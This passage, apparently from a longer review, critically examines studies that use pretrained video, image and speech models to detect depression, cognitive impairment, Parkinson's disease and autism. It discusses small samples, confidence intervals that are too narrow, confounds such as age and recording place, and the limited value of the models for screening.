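This could matter a lot in a psychiatric interview. A structured diagnostic interview skips follow-up questions when somebody answers no to the opening ones, so people with more symptoms tend to have longer interviews. Jiang and colleagues limited the speech and text to the open-ended part but describe no such limit for the video. The hidden Markov features helped with the face and heart rate, which both came from the video, and did little for voice or text.

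The team also found that higher depression and anxiety scores went with more visits to almost every state, and suggested that people with more severe symptoms may switch between states faster. But longer interviews would produce the same pattern. Dividing the counts by interview length would help separate the two explanations. Without that check, some of the advantage over DINOv2 may come from interview length, which an averaged embedding doesn't record.

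### Conversations with 39 people over 75

Mu and colleagues used recordings from I-CONECT, a trial that tested whether regular video chats could improve thinking in socially isolated people over 75. Participants talked with trained staff for half an hour, four times a week, about topics such as historical events and leisure activities. Of the 94 people in the chat group, 39 had taken an in-person cognitive test and had complete data. Clinicians had judged 17 to have normal cognition and 22 to have mild cognitive impairment, a decline greater than expected for the person's age that still lets them manage daily life. The team analysed only the first week, before the chats could change anyone's behaviour.

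They tried to predict eight outcomes, each reduced to two groups. Five of the cut-offs came from the median of these 39 people.

| Outcome | Cut-off | Best features | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical Dementia Rating | 0 or 0.5 | voice, text and demographics | 0.77 |
| Montreal Cognitive Assessment | median | demographics alone | 0.65 |
| Diagnosis of mild cognitive impairment | clinicians' judgment | voice, text and demographics | 0.69 |
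| Social isolation | published threshold | text sentiment | 0.74 |
| Neuroticism | median | text sentiment, hidden Markov | 0.66 |
| Negative affect | median | acoustics, hidden Markov | 0.74 |
| Social satisfaction | median | face, heart rate and demographics | 0.75 |
| Psychological well-being | median | face, heart rate and demographics | 0.72 |

For the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, a short test of memory and thinking, nothing in the recordings beat age, sex and years of education.

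Models built on features from DINOv2, WavLM and LLaMA had AUCs 11 points lower on average than the best models built on the simpler features. One notable exception was a random forest, which averages many decision trees that each learn from a random part of the data. It predicted the clinical diagnosis from WavLM embeddings alone with an AUC of 0.69, about the same as the best combined model.

Mu and colleagues then measured how much each set of features contributed to the best combined models, and the embeddings came near the bottom. They regard this as confirmation of the prediction results, but the formula they used makes it weak confirmation. It starts from SHAP values, which divide a prediction among the features that produced it. The score for a set of features m is proportional to

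(1/|F_m|) Σ |φ_j|

where φ_j is the contribution of feature j and |F_m| is the number of features in the set. The division is there to stop large sets from dominating, but it has a side effect. A hidden Markov set has eight features and the LLaMA embedding has 8,192. If both moved the predictions by the same total amount, the hidden Markov set would score 1,024 times higher. The ranking therefore shows how much each single number contributed, and a long embedding will tend to do badly on that measure even if it is useful as a whole.

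### How uncertain an AUC of 0.77 is

The main result is an AUC of 0.77 for the Clinical Dementia Rating, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.008. That interval is very narrow for a study of 39 people and is easy to misread.

The interval comes from 100 repetitions of the cross-validation, each of which shuffles the same 39 people into new training and test groups. The ±0.008 describes how much the average would change if the team reshuffled these people another 100 times. With 10,000 repetitions it would shrink to about ±0.0008, even with no new participants.

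A clinic would want to know how much the AUC might change with 39 different people. The Hanley–McNeil formula gives a standard estimate:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₂ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₂)

Here A is the AUC, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people with and without the condition. Q₁ is the probability that two random patients both score higher than one random control, which the formula approximates as A/(2 − A). Q₂ is the probability that one random patient scores higher than two random controls, which it approximates as 2A²/(1 + A).

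In this study, 19 people had a rating of 0.5 and 20 had a rating of 0. With A = 0.77, Q₁ is 0.626, Q₂ is 0.670 and A² is 0.593. The numerator is about 2.24 and the denominator is 380, so the standard error is about 0.077. The 95% interval runs from about 0.62 to 0.92, nearly 19 times wider than the published one. A random forest that used only age, sex and education reached 0.66, which is inside this interval. A study would need roughly 340 people to narrow the interval to ±0.05.

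Even the wider interval is probably too optimistic, because the formula assumes the model was chosen in advance. Mu and colleagues compared more than 60 combinations of features, classifiers and voting rules for each outcome and reported the best. With groups of 19 and 20, the AUC of a useless model has a standard deviation of about 0.09 around 0.5. The best of 60 useless models would reach about 0.72 on average if they were independent. The real combinations overlap heavily, so the expected best is lower, but an AUC of 0.66 or 0.69 for the best of so many is not strong evidence that the model works.

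For a single outcome, the difference between AUCs of 0.77 and 0.66 would have a standard error of about 0.12 if the errors were independent. The real standard error is probably smaller because both models were tested on the same people. The 11-point gap is an average over several outcomes, which makes it more convincing than any one comparison, but all of those outcomes come from the same 39 people.

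### Thousands of numbers and 25 people

Mu and colleagues used about 25 participants for training, six for validation and eight for testing. For each training participant, a WavLM embedding gives a classifier 1,024 numbers and a LLaMA embedding gives it 8,192.

As described in the first section, a linear classifier with far more input features than people can almost always fit random labels perfectly. There are about 33.6 million ways (2^25) to assign two labels to 25 people, and a classifier using embeddings this long could normally fit any of them.

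Decision trees use one number at a time, and they have a similar problem. Suppose that 12 of the 25 people are impaired and all 8,192 numbers are pure noise. Roughly 80 of the numbers would separate the two groups by chance with an AUC of at least 0.8 in one direction or the other. A tree selects such numbers, and most of them will fail on the next eight people. If the embedding also contained one number that really tracked impairment, with an AUC of 0.75, the tree would probably choose the chance separators instead. Among eight hidden Markov features, the expected number that reach 0.8 by chance is less than 0.1.

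So the small feature sets had a large advantage that was unrelated to how much information they contained. The results for neural networks are consistent with this. Mu and colleagues also trained two kinds of network on the full sequences of features, without averaging them first. For the dementia rating, the AUC was 21 points lower than the best conventional model's, and the median drop across the eight outcomes was 15 points. Mu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on 39 people.

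### Could the pipeline be at fault?

Both teams fitted hidden Markov models to the simpler features (facial expressions, acoustics, sentiment and heart rate) but not to the embeddings, so the two were not compared on equal terms. The reason was partly practical, since the covariance matrix of a 1,024-number embedding has 524,800 separate entries for each state. The teams would have had to compress the embeddings first, and neither tried this.

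A fairer comparison uses only the averaged features in the table from the 2024 study. For the face, DINOv2 did as well as averaged expressions on the two diagnoses and slightly worse on the two questionnaires. For voice, WavLM did better than the simpler features on two tasks, equally well on one and worse on one. For text, LLaMA did worse than sentiment scores on the diagnoses and slightly better on the questionnaires. Without the hidden Markov features, the simpler features lose most of their lead, keeping mainly the advantage of sentiment scores for clinical diagnoses.

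The choice of classifier also mattered. The usual test of a frozen model is a linear probe, but neither study trained one on the embeddings. Jiang and colleagues used logistic regression, a linear method, only for sets of fewer than 100 features, and gave the embeddings to boosted decision trees. Mu and colleagues did the same and added two other classifiers. Their boosted trees also had a learning rate of 1.0, ten times their software's default. At that rate each new tree corrects the errors of the previous ones at full strength, which makes overfitting more likely.

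Switching to a random forest greatly improved one result. With logistic regression or boosted trees, no voice features scored above 0.58 for the clinical diagnosis, but the forest scored 0.69 using the same WavLM embeddings from the same people. That gain of at least 11 points is as large as the average gap between the pretrained models and the best simpler features, though some of it may be luck, given how many combinations the team tried.

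The median splits make the tasks harder, but they are a less likely explanation for the embeddings' poor results. On the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, 68% of participants scored between 21 and 28, so a cut at 24 put many people with nearly identical scores in opposite groups. The clinical labels are also imperfect, since the dementia rating and the diagnosis disagreed for nine of the 39 people. Both problems affect every set of features, so they can't easily explain why the embeddings did worse than the others.

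The effect of the models' age is harder to judge. All three came out by 2023, and Jiang and colleagues suggested that later language models might overtake specialised sentiment models. The 2026 study still used the same three models as the 2024 one, so its results are evidence about old models.

Some evidence suggests that the I-CONECT videos contain more information than the averaged DINOv2 embeddings captured. A thesis, *Developing deep learning methods for cognitive impairment detection based on non-invasive data*, trained networks on facial video from the same trial and reports that features covering both space and time could help to distinguish mild cognitive impairment from normal cognition. Adding features of the interaction between participant and staff improved the predictions further. Because the networks learned from the diagnoses, these results suggest that the facial video contains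 useful information but do not show that frozen models can extract it.

### The winning features also came from pretrained models

Neither study cleanly compares pretrained models with measurements that people designed by hand. The sentiment scores, which gave the best result for social isolation and beat LLaMA on both diagnoses in the 2024 study, came from versions of RoBERTa, a pretrained language model. Other researchers had fine-tuned one version on about 16,000 emotional texts and another on 15 sets of reviews, and the Emory teams used them on patients without further training. The facial expression scores also came from neural networks, which were trained on labelled pictures of faces.

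The emotion model for text was right 66% of the time on its own test data, and the one for faces was right 63% of the time on a large collection of everyday photographs. These tools had the advantage of condensing each moment into a few numbers about emotion, which a classifier can learn from with only 25 or 60 people. This is also a form of transfer, because the models weren't trained on the clinical task. They learned from human labels for a related task, whereas DINOv2, WavLM and LLaMA had to supply useful features without such labels.

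## Transfer from video: faces and movement

The two Emory studies were too small to settle whether frozen embeddings contain clinical information. A much larger University of Rochester study, *Benchmarking Video Foundation Models for Remote Parkinson's Disease Screening* (Islam, Hossain and colleagues, 2026), used 32,847 webcam videos of 1,888 people, 727 of whom had Parkinson's. On every task, a frozen video model separated people with and without the disease far better than chance, with AUCs from 0.764 to 0.853. This is good evidence that frozen embeddings contain something that differs between the groups, but weaker evidence that the difference is the disease, because the people with Parkinson's were probably older and may often have recorded themselves in different places.

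### Sixteen tasks in front of a webcam

Participants recorded the tasks on a website, either alone at home or under supervision, after watching an instruction video. Five tasks involved the arms and hands: tapping the fingers, turning the palm over and back, opening and closing the fist, holding out the arms and touching the nose. Three were facial expressions: a smile, disgust and surprise. Five were speech tasks, such as holding a vowel or reading a pangram, a sentence that contains every letter of the alphabet. The researchers did not use the sound, so the models could use only the visible movements of the mouth and jaw. In the other three tasks, participants followed a target with their eyes, tilted their heads or counted backwards.

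*Validation of remote multimodal AI screening for Parkinson disease across diverse settings* (Islam, Adnan and colleagues, 2026) includes no walking task, although gait is a well-established sign of Parkinson's severity. The researchers left walking out because few homes offer enough space and a clear view of the whole body, and because people with advanced symptoms might fall.

The benchmark covered seven pretrained video models. The team left their weights unchanged and trained a small network with one hidden layer on the embeddings. This network is slightly more flexible than a linear probe, although the abstract describes it as linear. The team trained on 60% of the people, chose settings on another 20% and tested on the remaining 20%. For each task, the table shows the model that did best on the 20% used to choose settings, so the choice of model did not inflate the test results. Sensitivity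 is the share of people with Parkinson's whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the model does not flag.

| Task | Best model | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning the palm | V-JEPA 2, SSv2 version | 0.853 | 56.2% | 90.3% |
| Opening the fist | VideoPrism | 0.843 | 54.6% | 85.7% |
| Holding out the arms | V-JEPA 2, SSv2 version | 0.832 | 55.8% | 87.8% |
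| Touching the nose | V-JEPA 2, SSv2 version | 0.830 | 54.2% | 89.3% |
| Reading a pangram | VideoPrism | 0.813 | 50.1% | 86.8% |
| Following with the eyes | VideoPrism | 0.810 | 57.3% | 83.9% |
| Holding "o" | VideoPrism | 0.810 | 56.3% | 81.7% |
| Holding "e" | VideoPrism | 0.807 | 51.9% | 83.4% |
| Smile | VideoPrism | 0.803 | 51.4% | 84.1% |
| Surprise | V-JEPA 2, SSv2 version | 0.802 | 55.3% | 86.6% |
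| Counting backwards | VideoPrism | 0.800 | 52.8% | 83.0% |
| Tilting the head | VideoPrism | 0.793 | 52.5% | 81.0% |
| Disgust | V-JEPA 2 | 0.792 | 57.3% | 87.8% |
| Holding "a" | VideoPrism | 0.792 | 54.8% | 79.7% |
| Tongue twister | VideoPrism | 0.771 | 54.0% | 82.4% |
| Tapping the fingers | TimeSformer | 0.764 | 43.2% | 85.8% |

VideoPrism did best on ten tasks. It first learned to match 36 million videos with text about them, and then to fill in hidden parts of videos. Islam and colleagues recommend it for faces and speech. It came first on all five speech tasks, which is strong support for using it on speech, but the evidence for faces is weaker because a V-JEPA 2 model came first on two of the three expressions.

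V-JEPA 2 models did best on three of the five arm and hand tasks. Each time, the best model had already been fine-tuned on Something-Something v2 (SSv2), the collection of short clips of people moving objects mentioned in the earlier section on DINOv2. The fine-tuned version generally beat the plain one. As with the sentiment models in the Emory studies, labels from a related task outside medicine seem to have helped.

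### What a video model adds to an image model

A half-open hand looks the same in a single frame whether it is opening or closing, so a classifier that uses DINOv2's embeddings must compare frames to tell the two apart. A video model compares patches across time inside the network, so its embedding of a clip can represent direction and speed.

V-JEPA 2's advantage over DINOv2 is smaller when both models use the same classifier. V-JEPA 2 scored about twice as high as DINOv2 on SSv2, but the two models had different classifiers. Siméoni gave both the same "attentive probe", a small four-layer transformer that receives the patches from every frame. DINOv2 then reached 67.4% on SSv2 and V-JEPA 2 reached 73.8%. On the two other collections of action videos in that test, the models were within about a point of each other.

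So most of the original gap came from the classifier. A capable classifier can get a lot of information about movement from DINOv2's frame features when it receives all of them in order. But that classifier learned from more than 160,000 labelled clips, and a team with 100 patients can't train one like it. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a classifier of the same depth, so that model's published scores also depend on plenty of labelled data. The practical advantage of a video model is that it has already compared the frames, and a much smaller classifier may be able to use the result.

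*A Controlled Study of Self-Supervised Image and Video Pretraining under Limited Resources* (2026) compares the two kinds of training under equal conditions. A model trained to fill in hidden parts of videos did best at pose and tracking. A model trained with both that objective and DINOv2's beat each single-objective model on all six classification and segmentation tests. This suggests that models learn partly different things from the two objectives, and that a team measuring both posture and movement might want both.

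None of these tests involved patients. The Rochester benchmark did, but it included no image model, so it can't show whether V-JEPA 2 or VideoPrism would beat DINOv2 on Parkinson's disease. DINOv2's failure in the Emory interviews doesn't show this either, because that team sampled one frame per second and averaged over the whole conversation.

### Why finger tapping did worst

Finger tapping had the lowest AUC and by far the lowest sensitivity. Islam and colleagues think general-purpose embeddings miss such fine movements, and suggest models with higher resolution in time.

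The sampling rate makes this plausible. The team sampled videos at 15 frames per second, which gives fewer than four frames per tap if somebody taps four times a second, so the moment when the fingers are furthest apart will often fall between frames. Clip length could matter too, because a 16-frame clip lasts about one second and the clinician's score depends on whether the movement shrinks over ten taps. However, combining several clips from the same video did not improve results across the 16 tasks. The researchers suggest that short clips may contain most of the useful signal, or that their small network was too simple to combine the clips.

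The recordings may be a bigger problem. *Accessible, At-Home Detection of Parkinson's Disease via Multi-Task Video Analysis* (Islam, Adnan and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study from the same laboratory, used software to track the hand and compute 130 measures of tapping, including speed, width and interruptions. Although these measures were designed for this task, their AUC was only 0.749. Many participants had tapped fewer than ten times, often with the hand out of view, and no feature extractor can recover taps that the camera did not record.

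### Handcrafted features on the same videos

The 2024 study also compares handcrafted features with pretrained video models most directly, because it used both on the same people. The table shows the AUCs.

| Features | Smile | Finger tapping |
|---|---|---|
| Handcrafted | 0.836 | 0.749 |
| TimeSformer | 0.755 | 0.772 |
| UniFormer | 0.749 | 0.743 |
| ViViT | 0.739 | 0.737 |
| VideoMAE | 0.673 | 0.751 |

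The differences for tapping are too small to mean much with 176 people in the test set. For the smile, the handcrafted features scored 8 points higher than the best video model on 267 people, a difference less likely to be due to chance. All four models are older than V-JEPA 2 and VideoPrism, which might narrow the gap.

*Unmasking Parkinson's Disease with Smiles* (Adnan, Islam and colleagues, 2023) is the source of the smile features. Participants smiled three times, returning to a neutral face in between. Software estimated the strength of seven facial action units, which are movements of particular muscles. Action unit 12, for example, pulls up the corners of the lips. Other software measured distances such as the width of the mouth and the opening of the eyes. The team took the mean, variance and entropy of each measure over the video, which gave 42 numbers per person. A low average strength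 for action unit 12 pushed the prediction towards Parkinson's, as a clinician would expect, because the disease often reduces facial expression.

*NEJM AI* published a larger version of this study in 2025. According to Cheng and Shroff (2025), in *Machine learning models effectively screened for Parkinson's disease using smile videos*, the study had 1,452 participants, 391 of them with Parkinson's. The model reached an AUC of 0.833 on people from a US clinic and 0.815 on people in Bangladesh, and had trained on neither group. The best of the seven video models in the 2026 benchmark reached 0.803 on smile videos of people who were not in its training data but came from the same pool of recordings. The participants differ, so the comparison is loose, but a model using 42 named features did at least as well as a large pretrained model on what was probably a harder test.

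Adnan and colleagues found that adding disgust and surprise to the smile model, for a total of 126 features, made it worse on new groups. The AUC stayed at 0.89 in cross-validation but fell from 0.82 to 0.72 at the US clinic. Video embeddings are usually much longer than 126 numbers, so they may be even more prone to this drop.

The information in a face is also limited. The review *Digital Technologies for Symptom Monitoring in Parkinson Disease* describes a study in which an expert's rating of facial expression separated patients from healthy people with 75.9% accuracy, against 78.3% for automated analysis. The Rochester group says its own screening tool still uses handcrafted features for the face and hand because the number of patient videos is limited.

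### Self-reported diagnoses and very narrow intervals

Of the 727 people with Parkinson's in the benchmark, 445 (61%) reported the diagnosis themselves, and clinicians confirmed the other 282. Some of the 445 may not have the disease, and some people in the comparison group may have it without knowing. If such mistakes are random, they make the two groups more alike, so the models look slightly worse than they are.

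Label errors can't be assumed harmless when they correlate with something visible in the video. In the Rochester group's largest home study, everyone recorded without supervision and reported their own diagnosis, whereas patients at clinics had confirmed diagnoses. So the label's reliability depends partly on the setting, which can be visible in the video.

Most of these people also knew they had Parkinson's, and many had probably had it for years. In the 2024 dataset, those who gave a duration had lived with the disease for 6.6 years on average. A screening tool is meant for people without a diagnosis, whose signs are likely to be milder, so the AUC could be lower for them.

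The published intervals are misleadingly narrow because they do not measure how much the results would change with other people. For turning the palm, the 95% interval around the AUC of 0.853 is ±0.002. The team calculated it by retraining the small network from 30 random starting points and testing it on the same people each time. The repeated reshuffling in the second Emory study has the same limitation.

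The test set had at most about 378 people, of whom perhaps 145 had Parkinson's. With these numbers, the Hanley–McNeil formula from the previous section gives an interval of about ±0.04, roughly 20 times wider. That is too wide to show that turning the palm (0.853) is a better test than opening the fist (0.843), but the difference of 0.09 between turning the palm and finger tapping is probably real.

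Islam and colleagues resampled the test data instead, which is the better method, when they validated the screening tool. They tested it on two groups of new participants, with 91 and 67 recording sessions. The intervals for the two groups were ±8 and ±9 percentage points for accuracy, and ±10 and ±14 for sensitivity.

### Age and recording place as baselines

Parkinson's disease becomes more common with age, and faces and hands show age clearly. Islam and colleagues do not report how well age alone would predict the disease in their benchmark. The 2024 study allows a rough estimate because it lists, by decade, the ages of 746 people from the same recording platform. Of those with Parkinson's, 45% were 70 or older, compared with 16% of the others. Ranking people by decade of age alone gives an AUC of about 0.68.

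If the benchmark's participants were similar, its models started from a baseline of about 0.68 rather than 0.5, and they still scored 8 to 17 points above it. Subtracting the baseline doesn't show how much of a score comes from signs of disease, since a model could use those signs and apparent age together. Adnan and colleagues raised the same concern about their smile model, which might classify young people as healthy because of features that go with being young. A test on patients and controls of the same age would show how much of the signal remains.

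The place of recording is an even stronger clue to whether someone has Parkinson's. In the 2024 dataset, 142 of the 209 people who recorded at a Parkinson's wellness centre had the disease, compared with 91 of the 198 who recorded through a clinic and 39 of the 438 who recorded at home. A classifier given only the place would have an AUC of about 0.81, roughly the median for the benchmark's 16 tasks.

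This doesn't prove that the video models used the room. The benchmark has more than twice as many participants, and its mix of places may differ. But the team resized the videos and describes no step for cropping them to the face or hand, so the models probably received the background as well. Differences between tasks are some evidence that movement matters, though the camera also captures a different amount of the room in each task. Testing the frozen models separately on people who recorded at home would be a simple check. Handcrafted features are less exposed to this problem because a measurement such as mouth width contains no direct information about the background.

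### One correct positive in 18

Even if the models respond only to the disease, they would be hard to use for screening. If 100,000 people over 60 took the palm-turning test, about 1,000 of them would have Parkinson's, based on the usual estimate of about 1% for that age group.

- Of the 1,000 people with the disease, the model flags 56.2%, or 562, and misses 438.
- Of the 99,000 people without it, the model wrongly flags 9.7%, or about 9,600.
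- Only 562 of the roughly 10,170 positive results are correct, which is one in 18.

In the benchmark's own test set, about 70% of positives were correct, because a much larger share of the people had Parkinson's.

Ruling out a disease depends mostly on sensitivity, not on the high specificity that Islam and colleagues consider promising for "ruling out healthy individuals". The model misses almost half of the patients with Parkinson's, so in this example a negative result would lower a person's chance of having the disease only from 1% to about 0.5%.

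The researchers suggest that a poorly chosen threshold explains the low sensitivity. A lower threshold would catch more patients but also flag more healthy people. The Rochester group's screening tool, which combines data from the face, hand and voice, has this trade-off. On new participants under supervision, its sensitivity was 85.7% and its specificity 73.8%. At 1% prevalence, about one in 31 positive results would be correct.

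In the smile study's cross-validation, 23% of participants had Parkinson's and 73% of positive results were correct. In Bangladesh, where 14 of 149 participants (9%) had Parkinson's, only 36% were correct. If sensitivity and specificity had stayed the same, the lower prevalence alone would have reduced the figure to about 48%, which is about two-thirds of the drop. The rest came from the model doing worse on this group.

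### Autism in home videos

Parents can film a young child at home, which makes video attractive for detecting autism early. The best recent evidence comes from a language model that accepts video, which improved greatly with task-specific training. *Fine-tuning a multimodal large language model for clinician-grade autism behavioral scoring* (Honarmand, Azizian and colleagues, 2026) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to rate 30 behaviours, such as imitation and the quality of play, and to classify each child as autistic or not. The test set had 49 autistic and 50 non-autistic children.

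Before fine-tuning, Gemini identified 16 of the 49 autistic children (32.7%) and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 50. After the team fine-tuned it on 400 videos that clinicians had rated, it identified 31 (63.3%) and wrongly flagged 10. Its agreement with clinicians on individual behaviours rose from a kappa of 0.40 to 0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Of the 28 behaviours that the team could compare, its ratings got worse only for nodding or shaking the head.

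Honarmand and colleagues call the better diagnoses "zero-shot" because the fine-tuning used the 30 behaviour ratings and not the diagnosis. But clinicians choose these behaviours because they indicate autism, so the training was very close to the clinical task.

A random forest trained to predict the diagnosis from the fine-tuned model's 30 ratings did best, with an AUC of 0.859 (interval 0.777 to 0.922). The same method did not do significantly better or worse with clinicians' ratings, but 99 children are too few to show that the two sets of ratings work equally well. An earlier system built for autism reached 0.83 on 510 children, using home videos filmed to a set protocol. Gemini's ratings resemble handcrafted features more than an embedding, because each has a name and a clinician can check it.

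There is much less evidence for frozen embeddings such as DINOv2's. Luo, Yin and Dai (2026), in *Early Detection Methods for Autism Spectrum Disorder*, reviewed 65 sources and rated the evidence for video analysis of movement as preliminary, partly because studies were small and some may have had the same children in training and test data. They mention DINOv2 as a possible tool for home videos, but not a clinically validated one. They also warn that large models may pick up the background, the camera quality or the caregiver's behaviour instead of the child's development. For example, a parent who suspects autism might call the child's name more often.

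That warning is based on reasoning, not an experiment, but the Gemini data show how such a clue could arise. Among the 400 training videos, 85% of those from a US research project showed an autistic child, compared with 34% of those from YouTube and 32% of those from Bangladesh. A model could therefore improve its predictions by recognising the recording style. Predicting from the source alone would give an AUC of about 0.6 on the test children, so the source alone cannot account for the 0.859.

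## Transfer from speech: which conditions the models can hear

The Rochester team discarded the sound of its videos, although five of its tasks involved speaking. The broadest test of frozen models on sound alone is *SpeechDx* (Bhalla, Kieu and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Toronto. It ran 12 audio models on 27 tasks from 12 public datasets and trained a linear probe for each pairing of model and task. Performance depended more on the condition than on the model. Most of the models could detect aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, with an AUC above 0.9, but none could reliably detect depression.

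### Three stages of speaking

The benchmark sorts conditions by the stage of speaking that they disturb, a scheme from the speech researchers Visar Berisha and Julie Liss.

- Conceptualisation is deciding what to say. Depression acts here, since depressed people may give shorter answers, speak more slowly and vary their pitch less. The benchmark also puts emotions in this stage.
- Formulation is putting the idea into words. People with aphasia or Alzheimer's disease struggle to find words or build sentences.
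- Articulation is producing the sounds. Parkinson's disease and cerebral palsy weaken control of the speech muscles and cause dysarthria, which is slurred or imprecise speech. Stammering, respiratory infections and damaged vocal folds also belong here.

The scheme suggests that articulation problems should be the easiest to detect, because they change the sound directly. Depression should be harder, because it changes the sound only through what people want to say and how much energy they put into saying it.

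Bhalla and colleagues tested six speech models, including WavLM, HuBERT and OpenAI's transcription model Whisper. They also tested four general sound models and two specialised models, one for emotional speech and one for breathing sounds. They averaged each model's output over time to get one embedding per recording. They split the data by speaker, and replaced one dataset's official split because it had the same speakers in the training and test data.

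### What the probes could detect

The table shows eight of the detection tasks. For dysarthria and Parkinson's disease, the researchers used cross-validation, so every speaker was in a test set once.

| Condition | People tested | Best model | Best AUC | WavLM | Lowest AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 56 | AST | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 46 | Whisper | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.36 |
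| Aphasia | 42 | Qwen3-TTS-Tokenizer | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| Dysarthria (TORGO dataset) | 15 | Whisper | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Dysarthria (UASpeech dataset) | 28 | MMS | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| Parkinson's disease | 37 | AST | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| COVID-19 | 200 | WavLM | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| Voice disorders | 142 | WavJEPA | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.65 |

The stage of speaking that a condition affects only partly predicts these results. Results were poor for depression and good for dysarthria, as the scheme suggests. But results for aphasia and Alzheimer's disease, which belong to the same stage, differed by 22 points, and results for COVID-19, which affects the airflow that produces the voice, were no better than those for depression.

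Recording conditions and the severity of the illness may matter as much. The people with aphasia had mild to severe cases, and all did the same storytelling tasks. The COVID-19 volunteers recorded themselves on their own devices and reported their own test results. Bhalla and colleagues point out that most of their datasets compare healthy people with patients who have been ill for years, so early cases would probably be harder to detect.

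The datasets have few speakers, even when they have many recordings. TORGO has more than 9,000 clips from 15 people, and each test fold contains only three of them. An AUC of 0.91 from so few speakers is weak evidence of how well the model would work on new patients.

No model was best on every task. The researchers ranked the 12 models on each task and averaged the reciprocals of each model's ranks. For example, a model that came first, second and fourth on three tasks would score (1 + 1/2 + 1/4)/3 = 0.58. Over all 27 tasks, Whisper scored 0.44, Qwen3-TTS-Tokenizer 0.40, WavLM 0.38 and AST 0.37. AST's score is surprising because it started as an image model and learned from labelled everyday sounds, but it had the best AUC for both Parkinson's disease and depression.

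WavLM is within 3 points of the best model on six of the eight tasks in the table, and it is never more than 8 points behind. A team that chose WavLM in advance would therefore have lost little by not testing the others.

### Why depression scored lowest

The AUCs for depression ranged from 0.40 to 0.65. If about a quarter of the 56 people in the test set were depressed, as in the whole dataset, the AUC of a chance-level model would have a standard deviation of about 0.09. The AUCs of twelve such models, if independent, would typically range from about 0.35 to 0.65, nearly the same as in the benchmark. WavLM's AUC of 0.57 has a 95% interval from 0.40 to 0.73, and even AST's interval starts below chance, at 0.47. Bhalla and colleagues computed these intervals by resampling the test speakers, whereas the very narrow intervals in the Emory and Rochester studies were not computed this way.

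The probes did no better at estimating how severe the depression was. Their average error on the 24-point PHQ-8 was between 5.27 and 5.46 points. The scores have a standard deviation of 6.1, so predicting the average score for everyone would give an error of about 5 if the scores followed a normal distribution.

More training data of the same kind would probably not have made WavLM much better at detecting depression. Its AUC was 0.54 with an eighth of the training data and 0.57 with all 163 people. For Parkinson's disease, the same eightfold increase raised the AUC from 0.56 to 0.81.

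A probe on WavLM distinguished eight emotions with an AUC of 0.86 when actors spoke two fixed sentences, so a lack of information about emotion does not explain the result either. But the actors put strong emotion into a few seconds of speech, whereas the depression interviews lasted about 16 minutes. Averaging over a whole interview may dilute occasional signs of low mood, as it seemed to do for the French speakers in the section on embeddings.

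The tests were also unusually hard because the training and test data differed. A person secretly operated the animated interviewer in the training interviews, but it ran by itself in the test interviews, and people may talk differently to an automated interviewer. The data differed even more in the Alzheimer's task, where nearly all the training speakers spoke English and the test speakers spoke Greek. So 0.57 and 0.69 may understate how well WavLM could perform on these conditions in a single clinic with a consistent procedure.

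### Training on one condition and testing on another

If embeddings capture something general about illness, a probe trained on one condition might also work on a related one. Bhalla and colleagues tested this by training a probe on a source dataset and applying it unchanged to a target dataset. They counted all patients as one class and all controls as the other. For the emotion datasets, they used negative emotions such as anger and sadness in place of illness.

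| Trained on | Tested on | Best transfer AUC | Best AUC when trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | Aphasia | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Aphasia | Alzheimer's disease | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Dysarthria (TORGO) | Dysarthria (UASpeech) | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Dysarthria (UASpeech) | Dysarthria (TORGO) | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Dysarthria (UASpeech) | Parkinson's disease | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Emotion | Depression | 0.75 | 0.65 |

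Some of these transfers make clinical sense. People with aphasia and people with Alzheimer's disease both pause to search for words, and an average over a recording reflects how much of it is silence. Transfer from dementia to aphasia reached 0.94 and transfer in the other direction only 0.74, probably because aphasia is easier to detect. Each transfer came within 3 points of the best result for the condition it was tested on. Bhalla and colleagues suggest instead that probes trained on dementia capture a broader range of language problems, but the results in the table can be explained without this.

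The last two columns are not strictly comparable because the transfer probes were tested on everyone in the target dataset, while the ordinary probes were tested only on the held-out speakers. For depression, that means 275 people instead of 56, and the extra 219 had all talked to a human-operated interviewer. The apparent gain from 0.65 to 0.75 may therefore reflect an easier test.

### Choosing the best of 12 models

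For each pair, Bhalla and colleagues report the transfer result from whichever of the 12 models scored best on the target itself. A team with a new condition and no labels could not choose a model this way. It couldn't rely on the ordinary test results either, because in about half of the pairs the best model for transfer was not the best one in ordinary testing.

Choosing the best of 12 matters more here than in an ordinary test, because a transferred probe can be consistently wrong. Probes trained on the depression and emotion group had AUCs from 0.26 to 0.67 when tested on the aphasia and Alzheimer's group. With more than a thousand recordings, an AUC of 0.26 is too low to be chance. The probe had found something that separated patients from controls quite well, but it ranked them the wrong way round. The microphone, the room or the speakers' ages could produce such a pattern, and whether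 it raises or lowers the AUC on a new dataset may be a matter of chance.

The 12 AUCs in that test had a standard deviation of about 0.16. If there were no transfer and the AUCs scattered that widely around 0.5, the best of 12 independent models would still reach about 0.76 on average. The models resemble each other, so the expected best AUC is lower, but a best AUC in the 0.70s is weak evidence that two conditions share a clinical signal.

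The transfer between emotion and depression has better support. One model, emotion2vec+, was the best in both directions and on both emotion datasets, which would be unlikely by chance. Its probes trained on emotion reached 0.74 and 0.75 for depression, and those trained on depression reached 0.93 and 0.82 for negative emotion. The other 11 models scored between 0.38 and 0.58 for depression, so the result depends on a model trained on emotional speech and does not hold for general-purpose models like WavLM.

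The most surprising result came from probes trained on respiratory and voice problems, which reached an AUC of 0.83 on the depression and emotion group, again with emotion2vec+. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that basic features of the voice are useful for detecting conditions of thought and mood, and that a simple voice test could screen people before a more specialised test.

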